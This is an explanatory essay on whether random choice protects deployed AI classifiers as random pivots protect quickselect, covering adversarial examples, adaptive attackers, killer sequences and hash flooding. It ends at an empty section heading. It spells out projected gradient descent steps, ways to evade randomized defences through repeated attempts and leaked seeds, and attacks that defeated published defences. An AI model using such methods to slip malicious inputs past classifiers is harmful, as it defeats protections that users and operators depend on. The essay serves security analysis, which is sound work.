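# Does random choice protect deployed AI classifiers as random pivots protect quickselect?

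## Worst-case inputs, random draws and what an attacker may know

Quickselect is a standard algorithm for finding the k-th smallest item in a list. If it chooses its pivots by a fixed rule, an attacker who knows the rule can build a list that makes it very slow. Choosing pivots at random prevents this. The question is whether random choice also protects a deployed AI classifier, such as a spam filter or an image recogniser, against attackers who know how its defence works.

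Quickselect compares every other item in a list with one item, the pivot, to split the list into smaller and larger items, then continues with the part that contains the target item. How much of the list this removes depends on the pivot, and a bad pivot removes almost nothing. If a fixed rule chooses the pivots, someone can arrange a list on which nearly every pivot is bad (the "median-of-3 killer" does this to one common rule), and the running time then grows with the square of the list's length. Random pivots make the expected time linear (proportional to the length) on every list. The comparison with classifiers depends on the precise form of this guarantee.

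### Average, worst and expected performance

Worst-case analysis reports the cost of an algorithm on the most expensive input of a given size. Average-case analysis assumes that some inputs are more likely than others and reports the mean. For algorithms that make random choices, Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, uses a measure that combines the two, expected worst-case performance: the average cost on the worst input, where the average runs over the algorithm's own random choices. Write T(x, r) for the running time on input x with random draw r, meaning whatever random values the system uses in one run (a pivot, a seed, some noise, the choice of a model). The measure is then

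maxₓ Eᵣ[T(x, r)].

Here Eᵣ is the average over draws. The attacker picks x before the draw. The formula includes no assumption that some inputs are more likely than others.

Aspnes illustrates the difference with a card game. A dealer lays three cards face down, one of which is a queen. The player pays a dollar for each card turned over and receives two dollars on finding the queen, so the player gains a dollar if the queen is the first card turned, breaks even if it is the second and loses a dollar if it is the third. A player who always goes from left to right loses a dollar in the worst case, because a dealer who knows this puts the queen on the right. The same player breaks even on average if we assume the dealer is equally likely to put the queen in each place. A player who turns the cards in random order breaks even in expectation wherever the dealer puts the queen.

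The dealer cannot undo this by placing the queen cleverly, since the randomness comes from the player, but can undo it by learning the order in advance. A dealer who knows the order puts the queen last, and the player loses a dollar every time. In the formula, the maximum then moves inside the average, giving Eᵣ[maxₓ T(x, r)], which is never smaller than the original quantity and may be much larger.

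Quickselect and randomised classifiers also fail in different ways. Quicksort, the sorting relative of quickselect, always returns the right answer but sometimes takes longer than expected, which Aspnes calls a "Las Vegas" algorithm. A "Monte Carlo" algorithm runs for a fixed time and sometimes returns a wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong. A randomised classifier is much closer to a Monte Carlo algorithm. The usual remedy for Monte Carlo errors is to run the algorithm many times and take the majority answer. This works when the chance of error on the given input is well below one half, but it makes an error more likely on an input that most draws misclassify.

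### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example an email to "spam" or "not spam". Many are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and return the highest-scoring class. Developers train such a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a "loss", a quantity that is large when the correct class gets a low score.

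An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. For images, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires the altered image x′ to be close to the original x under some measure of distance, and the classifier's label for x′ to differ from the true one. The largest change the test allows is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Under the most common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε. A usual budget is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. With a change this small, the two images look the same to a person.

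The standard way to search for such an image is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a test of robustness. It uses the same calculus as training, but the weights stay put and the image moves, in the direction that increases the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

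Here y is the true label, L the loss and α the size of a step. The attack goes as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by α in that direction.
4. Project: reset any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value to the nearest value allowed.
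5. Repeat, often for hundreds or thousands of steps, and see whether the label has changed.

A pixel might start at 0.500, with a budget of 0.031 and steps of 0.010. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The next step would take it to 0.540, but the projection sets it to 0.531, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The attack makes thousands of these tiny changes at once, all chosen to push the loss in the same direction.

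PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods rarely miss a much worse image.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has changed them within the budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of the untouched images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones. The top entry labels 93.68% of the untouched images correctly and 73.71% of the attacked ones. Accuracy on untouched images is an average-case measure, while accuracy under attack approximates a worst-case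 one. The approximation can only be too high, because a better attack might still lower it.

Randomness makes successful attacks harder to count, since a classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Athalye and colleagues report some results under a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if all ten runs give a wrong label. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, instead decide the label by a vote over several runs. They also count only images classified correctly before the attack, which gives higher percentages than counting all images.

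For a classifier f with random draw r, the quantity that corresponds to quickselect's expected worst-case time is

max over δ of Pᵣ[ f(x + δ, r) ≠ y ],

the highest probability of a wrong label that any change δ within the budget can produce. For random pivots there is a theorem that keeps the expected time low on every list. Adding randomness to a classifier does not by itself keep this probability low. A change that fools the classifier under one draw may fool it under almost all of them, a tendency that researchers call transfer when the same thing happens between different models.

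### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Algorithm theorists and machine-learning researchers both speak of adaptive attackers, and they mean different things.

The theorists' usage goes back to work on online algorithms, which must answer each request before they receive the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines an oblivious adversary as one who knows the algorithm but must fix the whole sequence of requests before the algorithm starts. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. The two are equally strong against a deterministic algorithm, because the oblivious adversary can work out its answers beforehand.

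When an algorithm makes random choices, an adversary who reacts to its answers can do more harm than an oblivious one, who fixes the inputs in advance. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with paging, the problem of deciding which pages of data to keep in a small, fast memory. If the memory holds K pages, no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than K times as many page loads as the best schedule chosen in hindsight. A randomised method achieves a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K against an oblivious adversary, so for K = 100 the factor falls from 100 to about 5.2. They prove that randomisation brings no advantage against an adversary who reacts to the algorithm's answers and chooses its own schedule at the end, with hindsight. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) studies algorithms that must produce strings of an unknown language as an adversary reveals examples of it. Its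 gain from randomness also depends on assuming that the adversary fixes the order of the examples in advance.

In machine learning, an adaptive attack is designed after studying the defence. Athalye and colleagues require that the defence be complete before the attacker starts, and that only the agreed rules of the test limit how the attacker uses knowledge of it. Weaker attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of them already tested by their designers with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one by tailoring the attack more carefully. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) treats "adaptive" as a synonym for "whitebox", meaning full knowledge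 of the classifier and its defence, and *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) pairs "adaptive" with "defense-aware". Machine-learning papers also sometimes use "oblivious" for an attacker who does not know that a defence exists.

None of this involves reacting to random draws. Athalye and colleagues give their attacker the network's weights, the code of the defence and the distribution of the random values used at test time, but not the values themselves. Such an attacker can run a private copy with its own random draws and optimise against the average over many of them, as the attack called expectation over transformation does, but it cannot see the draw that will decide the outcome. So an attack that is adaptive in the machine-learning sense can come from an attacker who is oblivious in the theorists' sense, the kind that random pivots provably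 withstand. If a randomised classifier fails against this attacker, the cause must lie in the classifier or in what counts as failure, because the attacker has no powers that quickselect didn't also have to face.

### Four attackers

A responsive attacker sees effects of earlier random draws and uses them to choose the next input. This is separate from how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when the attacker has little or none, though they may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Either kind of attacker can be responsive or oblivious. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Gmail's file-type classifier, describes query attackers who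 watch how a deployed system treats their inputs and adapt the attack to what they see.

*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how much these differences matter. A computer has two pages of data and a cache that holds one of them at a time, initially chosen at random. A request for the other page is a "miss", after which the computer again picks at random which page to hold. The attacker wants every request to miss. An oblivious attacker succeeds for n requests with probability 1/2ⁿ, while one who sees the cache always succeeds. The table gives both probabilities for ten requests and adds two other attackers.

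| Attacker | What the attacker has when choosing inputs | Chance of ten misses in ten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, one attempt | The full algorithm, but no draws | 1 in 1,024 |
| Oblivious, repeated attempts | The same, and a fresh draw for each new attempt | 62% within 1,000 attempts |
| Responsive | The effects of all draws so far | Certain |
| Knows the seed | All draws, including future ones | Certain |

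An attacker needs no skill to submit the same input repeatedly. If an input succeeds with probability p on each independent draw, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An input that fools a classifier 5% of the time has a 92% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts. Many evaluations don't account for repeated attempts. The formal attack game of Sharad and colleagues, for instance, lets the attacker query the classifier freely but accepts only one adversarial version of each starting image, so its success rate measures single attempts.

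An attacker who knows the seed gains the most. Programs usually take their random values from a generator that expands a short seed into a long stream, and as Aspnes notes, the same seed gives the same behaviour. An attacker who has it therefore faces a fixed rule, and the ordinary worst case applies again. *Local Distributed Algorithms in Highly Dynamic Networks* (2018) includes an adversary who knows every random bit in advance, and intermediate adversaries who lack only the bits from the last few rounds.

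Draws can also leak without anyone publishing them. Chen and colleagues describe a program that flips a coin, asks the attacker for an extra choice only if the coin shows 0, and then asks for one final choice. An attacker who writes down "1, 0" in advance and never looks at the coin will still match it with the final choice every time, because the flip determines which entry the program reads last. An attacker can therefore see or exploit side effects, such as timing and the number of requests, as well as the official output.

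Four questions then decide how far the protection of random pivots carries over to another system.

1. Is there a single input that is bad for most random draws? No list is bad for most choices of pivot throughout a quickselect run. For a classifier this is something to measure or prove in each case.
2. What does the attacker see? The answer may be nothing, a label, a score, a response time or the seed itself, and it matters whether the system draws afresh for every input or keeps one draw for a long time.
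3. May the attacker try again? Fresh draws give an unlucky attacker new chances, unless the system limits attempts or notices them.
4. Is a single failure enough to lose? One slow run of quickselect costs some time, which later runs average out. One malicious file that gets past a filter may be all that the attacker wanted.

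## Quickselect, the median-of-3 killer and the limits of random pivots

C. A. R. Hoare published quickselect in 1961 under the name Find. *Fast Deterministic Selection* (Alexandrescu, 2017) describes it as the selection algorithm most used in practice. To find the k-th smallest item in a list, quickselect chooses one item as the pivot and partitions the list, moving smaller items to the pivot's left and larger ones to its right. This puts the pivot in its sorted position, p. If k equals p, the pivot is the item sought. If k is smaller than p, the algorithm continues with the items on the left. If k is larger, it looks for the (k − p)-th smallest item on the right.

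Quicksort uses the same partition step as quickselect but then continues with both sides. Most published work on bad inputs concerns quicksort, but much of it also applies to quickselect because both algorithms can choose pivots by the same rules.

Partitioning m items takes about m comparisons, so the number of comparisons in a run is roughly the sum of the sizes of all the lists it partitions. If every pivot splits its list in half, the sum is n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which stays below 2n. If every pivot is the smallest item left and the target is the largest, each partition removes only one item and the sum is about n²/2. For a million items, the first case takes fewer than two million comparisons and the second takes about 500 billion.

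The simplest rule takes the first item as the pivot. It does badly on sorted lists, which are common, because the first item is always the smallest. The median-of-3 rule looks at the first, middle and last items and takes the one whose value lies between the other two. On a sorted list this picks the median, which is the best possible pivot. The rule adds two or three comparisons per partition and does well on most lists, and the early C++ standard library used it for sorting.

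### A list built against the rule

Musser (1997), in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, describes lists that defeat the median-of-3 rule, following an idea from C. V. Stewart. Programming Praxis' *A Median-Of-Three Killer Sequence* (2016) works through the version with 20 items:

- First half: 1 11 3 13 5 15 7 17 9 19
- Second half: 2 4 6 8 10 12 14 16 18 20

In the first half of the list, small odd numbers alternate with large ones. The second half holds the even numbers in order. Suppose quickselect is looking for the 11th smallest item, one of the two middle values.

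In the first partition, the rule looks at the first item (1), the 11th (2) and the last (20). The median of these is 2, so 2 becomes the pivot. Only one item, the 1, is smaller. The partition swaps the 2 with the 11 in second place and leaves everything else where it was. The target is larger than the pivot, so the algorithm drops the 1 and the 2 and continues with 18 items:

- First half: 3 13 5 15 7 17 9 19 11
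- Second half: 4 6 8 10 12 14 16 18 20

The first of these is 3, the middle one is now 4 and the last is 20. The pivot is 4, and the partition swaps it with the 13. Again two items go, the 3 and the 4, and 16 remain:

- First half: 5 15 7 17 9 19 11 13
- Second half: 6 8 10 12 14 16 18 20

The rule's three positions now hold 5, 6 and 20. Each swap moves a large odd number away from these positions and leaves the next two smallest values at the front and in the middle. After the first partition, subtracting 2 from every remaining item gives the front half of the list the same pattern as before.

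Musser proves that for any length N divisible by 4 this happens at least N/4 times in a row. With 20 items there are five such partitions, of 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 items, which makes 80 in all. In general the sizes are N, N − 2, N − 4 and so on for N/4 terms, and their sum is

N · N/4 − 2 · (0 + 1 + … + (N/4 − 1)) = 3N²/16 + N/4.

For long lists the second term hardly matters, so the number of comparisons is about 3N²/16. These partitions remove only the lower half of the values, so an algorithm looking for the median has to perform all of them. Quicksort performs them too, so the formula can be checked against Musser's counts for sorting. The table gives numbers of comparisons.

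| Items | 3N²/16 | Quicksort on the killer list | Quicksort on a random list | Introsort on the killer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 187,500 | 199,100 | 11,900 | 28,800 |
| 4,000 | 3.00 million | 3.06 million | 57,200 | 140,800 |
| 16,000 | 48.0 million | 48.3 million | 265,700 | 662,000 |
| 64,000 | 768.0 million | 769.7 million | 1.24 million | 3.04 million |

At 64,000 items the formula is within a quarter of one percent of the count. The small excess is the ordinary cost of sorting what is left once the bad partitions are over. The killer list costs about 620 times as much as a random list of the same length, and the factor keeps growing with N. (Introsort, in the last column, is Musser's remedy.)

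The killer list works only against the exact rule it was made for. A reader of Programming Praxis found that the site's sample program slowed only sixfold on it because the partition routine did not put the pivot where the list requires. Another reader, whose routine did match the list, needed 0.39 seconds to sort ten random lists of 262,144 items and 349 seconds to sort ten killer lists. Adversarial examples are less specific to their target and often transfer to other models.

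Musser grants that killer lists probably turn up by accident less often than nearly sorted ones, but doubts that they are as rare as one order among N! equally likely ones. A very short program can print a killer list, so a probability distribution that favours the output of short programs gives such lists far more weight than typical random orders. Under one such distribution, called the universal distribution, quicksort's average time is quadratic. An average-case guarantee therefore depends on which distribution one averages over, which is a reason to want a guarantee for every list.

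### Why random pivots give linear expected time

Now suppose quickselect picks each pivot uniformly at random from the remaining items. We call a pivot central if at least a quarter of the remaining items are smaller and at least a quarter are larger. About half of the remaining items qualify, so a random pivot is central with probability about 1/2. In the 20-item killer list, for example, the values from 6 to 15 are central, wherever they appear in the list.

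Vigneron (2021), in *CSE515 Lecture 22*, derives the bound by dividing the run into phases. In the slightly simplified version below, each phase lasts until the next central pivot.

1. A central pivot removes at least a quarter of the items, whichever side the target is on. The first phase therefore starts with n items, the next with at most (3/4)n, the one after that with at most (3/4)²n, and so on.
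2. Since each pivot is central with probability 1/2, a phase takes two partitions on average, just as it takes two tosses on average to get heads.
3. A partition in phase j, counting from zero, costs at most (3/4)ʲn comparisons. The expected cost of the phase is at most 2 · (3/4)ʲn.
4. Adding up all the phases gives 2n · (1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + …) = 2n · 4 = 8n.

The bound is generous, because it credits a central pivot with removing only a quarter of the list and gives no credit for any progress that other pivots make. *Sesquickselect (2018)* gives the exact expected number of comparisons. When n is large and the target lies a fraction α of the way up the sorted list, the number is about

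2n · (1 − α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)).

For the median, α is 1/2 and the formula gives 2(1 + ln 2)n, or about 3.39n comparisons. Finding the median of 64,000 items therefore takes about 217,000 comparisons on average, on the killer list or any other. Targets nearer to either end take fewer, down to about 2n for the smallest or largest item.

The derivation depends on the pivot's rank, meaning its place in the sorted order, and not on the order of the list. A uniformly random item has a uniformly random rank however an attacker has arranged the items. If all items are different, the whole distribution of running times, and not just the mean, is therefore the same for every order. An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the draw gains nothing by choosing the order. (In terms of game theory's minimax principle, the random pivot is a mixed strategy that does equally well against every arrangement.)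 This symmetry protects quickselect more than unpredictability alone could, and a classifier has no obvious counterpart to it, because its inputs are not rearrangements of one another and some may be hard for every draw.

The symmetry fails when a list has many equal items, and such a list can be slow for every random draw. Musser notes that the partition has to handle equal items with care. Suppose a list holds 64,000 copies of the same number, and a careless routine always sends items equal to the pivot to the same side. If the target is on that side, every partition removes only the pivot. Choosing the pivot at random doesn't help, because all the pivots are equal. The fix is a partition routine that spreads equal items over both sides or sets them aside.

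With random pivots, the worst run still takes about n²/2 comparisons, but it is very unlikely. The mean alone gives a crude bound, because a quantity that is never negative exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t. For the median of 64,000 items, a run as slow as the killer's 768 million comparisons would take about 3,500 times the mean, so its probability is below 1 in 3,500. The true probability is far smaller. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker, because each run has the same expected number of comparisons. A thousand submissions take a thousand times 3.39n comparisons on average, and that average already includes the rare slow runs.

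It also matters where the randomness enters. Random pivots protect quickselect better than random noise in the data does, and they leave the data unchanged. *On Smoothed Analysis of Quicksort and Hoare's Find (2009)* analyzes the case of noisy data. An attacker chooses n values between 0 and 1, a separate random number of up to d is added to each, and quickselect runs with the ordinary median-of-3 rule. On the worst list, the expected number of comparisons is at least a constant times (n/(d + 1)) · √(n/d). With d = 1, where the noise is as large as the whole range of the values, this grows like n to the power 1.5. The bound becomes linear only when d reaches about the cube root of n. For a million items, that means noise a hundred times as large as the range of the original values. Noise that large almost entirely determines the order of the list, so the median quickselect finds has little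 to do with the original one.

### Musser's own remedy

Musser rejects random pivots as too slow, although the median-of-3 killer is often cited as an argument for them. He argues that a single random item is on average a worse pivot than the median of three, and that choosing three items at random spends too much time generating random numbers. That judgement reflects the machines and random number generators of the 1990s, and he agrees that random pivots would make a quadratic run extremely unlikely.

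Musser keeps the median-of-3 rule and has the program watch its own progress. The resulting algorithm, introsort (for "introspective sort"), works as follows.

1. Before starting, set a limit of 2 log₂ N, with the logarithm rounded down, on how many partitions deep the sorting may go. For 100,000 items the limit is 32.
2. Sort as quicksort does, and lower the remaining limit by one with each further level of partitions.
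3. If the limit reaches zero while a part of the list is still unsorted, finish that part with heapsort, a slower algorithm whose time is proportional to N log N on every list.

In the worst case, partitioning takes at most about N comparisons per level, because the partitions on a level involve each item at most once, and there are at most 2 log₂ N levels. The calls to heapsort work on separate parts of the list and together use at most a constant times N log N comparisons. The total is therefore at most proportional to N log N for any input. This bound doesn't depend on luck or on keeping the program secret from an attacker.

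On the killer list of 64,000 items, the limit is 30. Thirty partitions of nearly 64,000 items make about 1.9 million comparisons, and heapsort alone takes 1.05 million. Together these account for nearly all of introsort's 3.04 million. On a killer list of 100,000 items, Musser measured 0.83 seconds for introsort and 172 seconds for plain quicksort on the same machine. On random lists the two algorithms made the same number of comparisons, so the protection added almost no work in ordinary use.

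An attacker can still target the monitor. Musser constructs "two-faced" lists, which begin like a killer list for just long enough to use up the limit and are random after that. Introsort switches to heapsort on them, although quicksort would soon have recovered. This slows the sort by only a modest factor, because the attack can do no more than trigger heapsort. *Introspective sorting and selection revisited* (Valois, 2000) later combined monitoring with randomness. Its version checks progress after a small constant number of partitions and makes random choices if progress is poor, so a false alarm wastes less time.

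For selection, Musser proposes introselect, which switches from quickselect to a slower method that takes linear time on every list if partitioning makes too little progress. A logarithmic limit on depth would allow a worst case proportional to N log N, which is longer than selection should take. A constant limit would be too strict, because even a run with good pivots needs more partitions as the list gets longer, so sufficiently long lists would nearly always trigger the slower method. Musser suggests two tests that avoid both problems. One requires any k consecutive partitions, for some fixed k, to cut the list at least in half. The other requires the sum of the sizes of all the lists so far to stay within a fixed multiple of N.

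Such a method has existed since 1973, when Blum, Floyd, Pratt, Rivest and Tarjan published what programmers now call median of medians. It divides the list into groups of five, finds the median of each group, and then uses the median of all those medians as the pivot. Half of the groups have a median no larger than the pivot, and each of these groups contributes three items that are no larger either. At least three tenths of the list therefore lies on or below the pivot, and by the same reasoning at least three tenths lies on or above it. Alexandrescu writes the cost as

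C(n) ≤ C(n/5) + C(7n/10) + 6n/5 + n,

where the terms stand for finding the median of the medians, continuing with what is left, computing the small medians and partitioning. Since 1/5 and 7/10 add up to less than 1, the cost stays linear, at no more than 22n comparisons. The method is seldom used alone because it compares and moves items so much, which is why Musser keeps it in reserve. Alexandrescu's paper goes on to develop faster variants that beat the standard GNU C++ routine in its tests, with no randomness and no fallback.

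Random pivots are therefore only one of several ways to protect quickselect from hostile lists. The alternatives put a firm limit on running time, whereas random pivots limit only its expected value. Monitoring works because the program can detect slow progress as it happens by counting the remaining items, then switch to a fallback that gives the same correct answer. A classifier about to return a wrong label usually has no such count to check, and it may have no slower procedure that is known to be right.

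C++ libraries adopted monitoring at different times. *libstdc++'s Change std::nth_element to O(N log N) worst case (2006)* added introselect to the GNU C++ library's selection function. The LLVM project's competing library kept a quadratic worst case for sorting until 2022, when its sorting function got a depth limit. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond (2022)* reports that about one call in several thousand at Google then reached the heapsort fallback, and that overall speed did not improve measurably. Real data had rarely caused problems, so the change matters mainly for programs that might receive input from an attacker.

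A selection function in the programming language Rust was plain quickselect, although it was documented as running in linear time. Everling (2023), in *Add heapsort fallback in select_nth_unstable*, gave it an iteration limit, and Rust's *select.rs* now falls back on median of medians, which makes the documentation correct.

### An attacker who answers the comparisons

All the attackers so far finish the list before the algorithm starts. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes one who makes up the list while the algorithm runs. This attacker also defeats random pivots.

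The attack is possible because qsort, the C library's sorting function, never examines the items it sorts. It is meant for data of any kind, so it calls a comparison function supplied by the user whenever it needs to know which of two items is smaller. McIlroy's comparison function has no fixed data behind it. It assigns the values during the run, in whatever way will slow the sort most.

McIlroy calls an item "gas" while its value is undecided and "solid" once the function sets it. Every item starts as gas, and the function follows three rules.

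- If both items are gas, make one of them solid, with a value higher than that of every earlier solid item, and then compare the two.
- If one is gas and the other solid, the solid item is smaller.
- If both are solid, compare their values.

The aim is to make the pivot solid as early as possible, because a solid pivot is smaller than all the gas, so nearly all items land on its high side. The function isn't told which item is the pivot, but it can use a guess based on the fact that the pivot takes part in every comparison during a partition. When two gas items are compared, the function fixes the one that was also in the previous comparison and remained gas, if there is one. The pivot therefore becomes solid no later than the second comparison of two gas items in a partition.

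Suppose the algorithm draws C as its pivot from five items, A to E. It first compares A with C. Both are gas, and the function has no information yet about which is the pivot, so it may make A solid with value 0 and leave C as gas. The algorithm then compares B with C. Because C was also in the previous comparison, the function makes C solid with value 1, and B is larger. D and E are still gas, so they are larger than C too. The partition leaves A below the pivot and B, D and E above it, although the function had no information about the draw beforehand. If the algorithm had drawn E, then E would have received the low value.

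Random pivots fail here because the gas items have no fixed ranks when the pivot is drawn. Once comparisons reveal which item was drawn, the comparison function gives it a low rank. The input x therefore depends on the draw r, but the guarantee on expected worst-case time holds only when x does not depend on r. Two comparisons are enough for the attacker to identify each pivot without knowing the seed.

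The function's answers are always consistent. Solid items rank below gas, and items that solidify later rank above those that solidified earlier, so the values form an ordinary list by the end of the run. Running the algorithm on that list from the start, with the same pivots, would give the same result for every comparison.

The most important conditions McIlroy states for the attack are that choosing a pivot takes a constant number of comparisons, and that the comparisons in a partition happen one after another and all involve the pivot. Every quicksort implementation McIlroy had seen met them. The first condition explains why better sampling is of limited use. A median of three makes the attacker fix the values of two items before the partition, the pivot and one item below it, so each partition removes two items and the total is about n²/4 comparisons. Taking the middle item as the pivot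 did no worse in McIlroy's measurements. Median of medians resists the attack because its number of comparisons grows with the list, which forces the attacker to fix many values before there is a pivot.

A comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test file based on McIlroy's program, lists how many comparisons the attack forces four methods to make on 4,096 items.

| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
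| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Quicksort by Bentley and McIlroy, with larger samples for the pivot | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

The count for random pivots is 41 more than n²/2, so each partition removed little more than the pivot. Against this attacker the random method does about five times worse than a deterministic one that takes more samples. Introsort's depth limit for 4,096 items is 24, and 24 partitions plus a heapsort take about 147,000 comparisons, close to the recorded number. Introsort, which Musser published two years before McIlroy's paper, is a defence with almost no loss of speed. McIlroy's claim that implementers cannot defend against all inputs without a great sacrifice of speed is right for quicksort with no fallback, but not for introsort.

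McIlroy's paper deals with sorting, but the attack extends to selection because it works on the partitions, and asking quickselect for an item near the top can make it keep the large side. The programmer Orson Peters, writing as orlp, demonstrated this in *libc++ std::nth_element is quadratic, should be linear* (2021). Peters shuffled 6,400 items at random, which has the same effect as choosing pivots at random, then ran LLVM's selection function with a comparison function like McIlroy's. The selection function made 10,259,188 comparisons, roughly n²/4.

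The result led to a dispute over what "linear on average" means. The C++ standard requires the selection function to be linear on average, and a participant named danlark1 had argued that quickselect meets this requirement. orlp replied that the comparison function is a perfectly valid ordering and that the run takes quadratic time however the list is shuffled. danlark1 objected that the standard refers to the position an item would have in the sorted range, which is unclear if the order depends on which comparisons are made during the run. Both have a point. The comparisons are consistent within any single run, but a guarantee about averages requires a fixed input, and here no list exists before the run whose orders could be averaged over.

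### Replaying the finished list

Few services let strangers supply a comparison function. Most accept data and do the comparing themselves, so an attacker can't adapt during the run. But McIlroy's method produces an ordinary list, which the attacker can build beforehand on a private copy of the software and submit.

If the service chooses pivots by a fixed rule, it picks the same ones as the attacker's machine did, and the finished list slows it just as much. orlp fed such a list of 6,400 items back to LLVM's selection function, using plain numerical comparison, and counted 10,255,991 comparisons. In *slice::select_nth_unstable has O(n^2) complexity*, orlp did the same with 100,000 items on Rust's function, before it was repaired, and counted 1,875,713,006. The attacker only has to be able to run the rule, not know how it works.

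The finished list was bad for the pivots drawn while the attacker was building it. If the service draws new random pivots, the list should take no more comparisons on average than any other order of the same items. For Peters's task of finding an item next to the top among 6,400, the formula for random pivots gives about 12,800 expected comparisons. The replay against the fixed rule took about 800 times as many.

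Random pivots don't protect the service if the attacker knows the seed of the generator that produces them. Kazmenko (2013), in *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot*, describes this case for quicksort, where a killer list constructed under one seed causes the same quadratic run whenever the program restarts with that seed. Extending this to quickselect with seeded pivots is a deduction, though a safe one, because an attacker who has the seed faces a fixed rule, and Peters's replays show that fixed rules can be attacked.

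An attacker must know the generator's state when the run begins, not only its seed. If a program seeds its generator once and then serves many users, each request advances the generator, so an attacker who knows the seed but has lost count of the requests would build the list for the wrong pivots. Some programs reset the generator to a constant before each call, perhaps to make their tests repeatable, and an attacker who knows the constant can then predict every pivot. Quickselect can easily prevent this by starting each run from a new, unpredictable seed, because it does not need to remember its pivots once the run is over. A hash table cannot change its seed as freely, because it needs the same seed to find the items it has stored.

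## Hash tables: random seeds in deployed software

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly by name, or "key". Web servers, for instance, use one to hold the fields of a submitted form. Many programming languages now add a secret random seed to their hash tables to stop attackers from slowing them down, and researchers have tested this protection on real software for more than a decade.

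The table has ℓ numbered slots. A hash function H turns each key m into a number, and the key goes in slot H(m) mod ℓ, the remainder when that number is divided by ℓ. In the simplest design, each slot holds a list of the keys that landed there. To insert a key, the program compares it with every key already on its slot's list, in case it is a duplicate.

Suppose a program inserts 100,000 keys into a table with 100,000 slots. If the keys spread out as random ones would, each new key meets half a key on average, which makes about 50,000 comparisons in total. If all of them land in the same slot, the first key meets none, the second meets one, the third meets two, and so on. The total for n keys is

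0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

or about n²/2. For n = 100,000 this is 4,999,950,000 comparisons, roughly 100,000 times as many as before. It is also the sum that quickselect produces when every pivot removes only one item.

### Choosing keys that collide

Two keys collide if they land in the same slot. Sending a program many colliding keys to slow it down is called hash flooding. The name comes from a comment in the source code of dnscache, a program released in 1999. Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote dnscache, made it stop searching a list after 100 entries. A cache still works if it loses an entry, but most programs have to keep all the data they receive.

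Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how much damage the attack could do. The hash function in the programming language Perl read a key one character at a time, updating a running value. Crosby and Wallach found 46 eight-letter strings that returned this value to where it started. Joining these strings three at a time, with repeats allowed, gave 46³ = 97,336 keys with the same hash. Inserting about 90,000 of them took Perl 5.6.1 6,506 seconds, or nearly two hours. Perl 5.8.0, which used a different hash function, took under two seconds to insert the same keys but 6,838 seconds to insert keys built against its own function.

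They also attacked Bro, a program that monitors a network for intruders. Attack traffic sent at less than dial-up modem speed made it drop 71% of incoming packets, which could let a second attack go undetected.

Since colliding keys work only against the function they were made for, one remedy is to pick the function at random. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, which Carter and Wegman had introduced in 1979. It uses a family of functions hₖ, one for each value of a secret k, such that for any two different keys M and M′

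Pₖ[ hₖ(M) = hₖ(M′) ] ≤ ε,

where ε is small. Suppose that ε is 1/ℓ, the rate at which two keys would share a slot by pure chance. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n keys, so the expected number of colliding pairs is at most n(n − 1)/(2ℓ). Each comparison during insertion involves one such pair. For 100,000 keys and as many slots, the expected total is therefore at most about 50,000 comparisons, whichever keys the attacker picks.

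Like the guarantee for random pivots, this one holds only if the attacker fixes the input before the program draws its seed. A few collisions do no harm, because an attacker needs thousands of keys in one slot to slow the program noticeably.

### The seeds of 2011 and 2012

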